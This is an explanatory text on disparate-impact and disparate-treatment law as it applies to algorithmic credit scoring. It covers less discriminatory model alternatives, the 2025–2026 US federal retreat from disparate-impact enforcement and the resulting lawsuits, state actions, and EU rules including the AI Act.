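American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group and has no adequate justification. A lender can cause a disparate impact without intending it and without knowing anyone's race.

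The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971 in the employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, traces the later history. The Court accepted such claims for age discrimination at work in 2005 and for housing in 2015. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers lending of every kind, allows them.

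To prove disparate impact, a plaintiff must identify a policy that causes the gap in the figures, because the gap alone is not proof. The defendant can then show that the policy serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another available policy would serve that need with less effect on the group.

The lender in the three-score example never uses group membership, so it commits no disparate treatment. But it approves 50 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B, a ratio of 62.5 per cent, which is well below the four-fifths level that federal employment regulators adopted in the 1970s as a rough warning sign. The lender could reply that it would expect to lose money on each applicant it refuses, which is a strong justification if its scores are accurate. The case would then depend on whether a better policy exists.

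### When the remedy is discrimination too

A lower cutoff for group A would close the gap but expose the lender to a claim that it discriminates against group B. Two applicants with the same 0.70 chance of repaying would get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment even if the lender's motive is good. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a credit-scoring system may use age in limited ways, but no other protected characteristic.

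Several of the training methods described earlier have this problem. The lottery that achieved demographic parity and the Bisimulator method both treat people with the same record differently depending on their group, so an American lender could hardly use either for ordinary loans.

Lenders have more freedom with methods that use group data only to build or test a model. Reweighing past cases, predicting a better target and buying more informative data can all produce a policy that treats applicants with identical records alike. The law is less clear on whether a lender may choose such a policy *because* of its effect on a group. In a 2009 opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that making decisions because of their racial outcomes is discriminatory, even when the aim is to avoid a disparate impact.

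The CFPB's new commentary creates a similar difficulty by prohibiting neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. Because this wording also covers advantages, a lender may be at legal risk if it adds a variable only to raise one group's approvals. The risk is lower if the lender adds the variable because it predicts repayment.

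### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a policy that meets the lender's needs about as well as the current one but with a smaller disparity between groups. These can exist because different models may earn nearly the same profit while approving different people. Approving applicants close to the break-even cutoff adds almost nothing to profit but can substantially change a group's approval rate.

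Suppose the lender in the three-score example can buy records of rent payments. Among the low scorers in each group, the lender can use the records to identify the 40 per cent who repay with probability 0.85, while the rest repay with probability 0.60. Each loan to a safer applicant brings an expected profit of 1. With 100 applicants from each group, the lender can make 20 more loans in group A and 8 more in group B, for an extra expected profit of 28. If the records cost 0.14 per applicant, the extra profit exactly covers their cost.

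The approval rates are now 70 and 88 per cent, so their ratio has risen from 62.5 to 79.5 per cent. A lender that cares only about profit would have no reason to prefer either model if it weren't for disparate-impact law. The law gives it a reason to favour the second, because a plaintiff could use that model to defeat the lender's justification for the first.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists among simple scoring models. Their method looks for the model with the smallest gap in error rates between groups, while keeping overall errors within limits that represent the lender's needs. It either finds an alternative or proves that none exists among models of that type. On real consumer-finance data, they found that ordinary training can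 produce disparities that a lender could have avoided. If the test finds no alternative, a more complex model, or data the lender has not collected, might still do better.

In Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data, described earlier, predicting avoidable cost was an alternative of this kind, since it suited the aim of saving money better and selected more Black patients. Alcarva's digital lender is a harder case because reweighing greatly reduced the disparity but also made the model slightly less accurate. A court would have to decide whether the new model still met the lender's needs. A developer who compares hundreds of models will also find some that look fairer by luck, so the comparison should use applicants whose records were not used in training.

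### The federal government abandons disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In August the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which examines many American banks, removed disparate impact from its examination manual and said it would look only for disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The CFPB closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact and ended orders based on it, according to *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, by the law firm Hinshaw.

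The CFPB then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had indicated that lenders could be liable under an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The new version, published on 22 April 2026, states that the Act does not provide for that test. It took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

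The CFPB bases its main argument on the wording of the statutes. Employment law prohibits actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and housing law prohibits actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court read those phrases as referring to consequences. The credit law, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, has no comparable phrase. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB gives the text more weight than the reports.

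Opponents answer that Congress wrote the credit law soon after *Griggs* and used language from that decision. The Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision also complicates the CFPB's position, because it allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on property transactions that likewise contains no phrase about effects. The CFPB responds that the Court barely explained this part of its decision and relied on a precedent in which neighbouring words did refer to effects. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thought it unclear whether courts would accept the CFPB's reading.

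The CFPB also gives practical reasons, as it fears that the threat of liability pushes lenders to take race into account and deters them from trying new or cheaper methods. One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. The self-confirming error described earlier is a counterexample, because the lender never learns that it is giving up profit.

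The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has brought credit discrimination cases against car dealers, announced on 7 August 2026 that it too would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The two commissioners voted unanimously, and the agency eased some obligations from its earlier settlements.

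The FTC gives its reasons in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It argues that Congress never gave it this power, and that a business can reliably protect itself from such claims only by balancing its outcomes by race. Because almost any policy affects groups differently, it adds, regulators can choose whom to accuse. It also distrusts the statistics, because when lenders hold no data on race, investigators infer it from surnames and addresses, a method that critics say often misclassifies members of minorities.

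In a disparate-impact case, the Supreme Court requires the plaintiff to identify a policy that causes the difference in outcomes, and lets the defendant justify that policy. The FTC's press release overstates the doctrine by describing it as a presumption that such a difference must result from unlawful discrimination. The FTC's better argument is that the defence offers little protection in practice, so cautious firms behave as if it did not exist.

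The Justice Department supported both agencies' legal position in June 2026. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in an opinion that the FTC cites, that the credit law prohibits only intentional discrimination. Another opinion that month found it unconstitutional for the federal government to coerce employers into decisions motivated by race.

These agencies cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Rejected job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and rejected mortgage applicants can do so under the Fair Housing Act. People refused a car loan, credit card or small-business loan can now succeed with a federal disparate-impact claim only if they persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the law. Disparate treatment, including the deliberate use of proxies, remains illegal for every type of credit.

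### Credit programmes for underserved groups

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains an exception for lenders that treat groups differently to help them. Under a special purpose credit programme, a lender can offer loans to a defined class of people whom its usual standards would exclude. Liu and colleagues' proposal, in which a lender gives up a set amount of profit to improve a disadvantaged group's credit scores, would fit best under this exception.

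Until July 2026, a for-profit lender could restrict such a programme to people of a particular race or sex if it had a written plan and met certain conditions. The CFPB's new rule forbids for-profit lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. They can still use other protected characteristics, such as age, but they need evidence that each borrower would otherwise have gone without the credit because of that characteristic. This will be hard to document because refusing people credit for such reasons is generally illegal.

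Lenders can still select people by their circumstances. The CFPB gives the example of products for people who have little credit experience or whose past lenders do not report to credit bureaus. A bank could therefore make trial loans to people with thin credit files, as long as it offers them regardless of race.

The NCUA, the federal regulator of credit unions, announced on 25 August that it and six other agencies had withdrawn a 2022 statement encouraging lenders to set up these programmes (NCUA, 2026). Craig Trainor, an assistant secretary at the housing department, said that no such statement could override the Fair Housing Act's ban on racial discrimination. He wanted lenders to use only economically relevant criteria, a position close to the single-cutoff view of fairness.

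### The lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs have asked federal courts to strike down the new Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, with another non-profit and two fair-lending consultancies. They argue that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority and did not follow required procedures, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They also dispute the appointment of the CFPB's acting director.

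The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent them. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the Center, sets out their case. The plaintiffs want to restore the effects test and the former rules on special purpose programmes, which they consider important for reducing the racial wealth gap. One of their lawyers argues that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in disguised forms, as lenders adopt AI.

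The plaintiffs also challenge a narrower rule on discouraging people from applying. Regulation B now prohibits only statements that would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. Rouzer says the earlier protections had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they chose where to open branches or advertise. An advertising system that maximises clicks could leave a group unaware of a loan without making any discouraging statement. Meta's settlement addressed this problem only for housing adverts.

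To support the case, Rouzer cites a finding that in 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. This is better evidence than a raw gap in approvals, but it does not establish intent, because applicants may differ in ways the figures leave out and a neutral rule can also produce a gap. If a neutral rule is the cause, a disparate-treatment claim would fail, and the plaintiffs would need the effects test to challenge the rule.

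### What the states are doing

California increased its oversight of lenders with the California Fair Lending Examination Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed (McNamara, 2026, *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust*). The bill became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 801*).

The June version required the state's financial regulator to examine banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders at least every four years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026). Examiners were to check compliance with existing discrimination laws, so the bill added inspections but no new test of fairness. Its sponsor, Mia Bonta, later described it as requiring regular examinations of "covered mortgage lenders". In a statement published by the Greenlining Institute, which campaigned for the bill, she said California was filling a gap left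 by the federal government.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, over its use of automated models. She alleged that the company had failed to test its models adequately and had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. A lender that uses this average can count other people's defaults against a reliable borrower, as did the bank that judged people by neighbourhood.

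A nationwide lender may now face pressure from both state and federal regulators. The FTC acknowledges that its policy does not override state law, but warns that complying with state law will not necessarily protect a company from federal enforcement. If the lender changes a model to reduce a disparity that a state regulator has criticised, it will need to show that the new model doesn't favour anyone because of race.

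### Credit scoring in the European Union

The European Union prohibits both forms, which it calls direct and indirect discrimination. Under its Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services available to the public, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Accurate statistics do not always excuse direct discrimination. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on actuarial grounds.

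The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes automated systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before first using such a system, a lender must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

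The EU AI Act does not require demographic parity, equal opportunity or any maximum gap between groups. It makes gaps easier to measure, though, by letting developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. In the United States, by contrast, lenders generally cannot ask applicants for their race outside mortgage lending, so anyone checking their models often has to guess it.

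As adopted, the EU's AI Act would apply its requirements for credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date depends on the outcome of that proposal. EU discrimination law and data-protection rules already apply. The data-protection rules restrict fully automated decisions, and in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.
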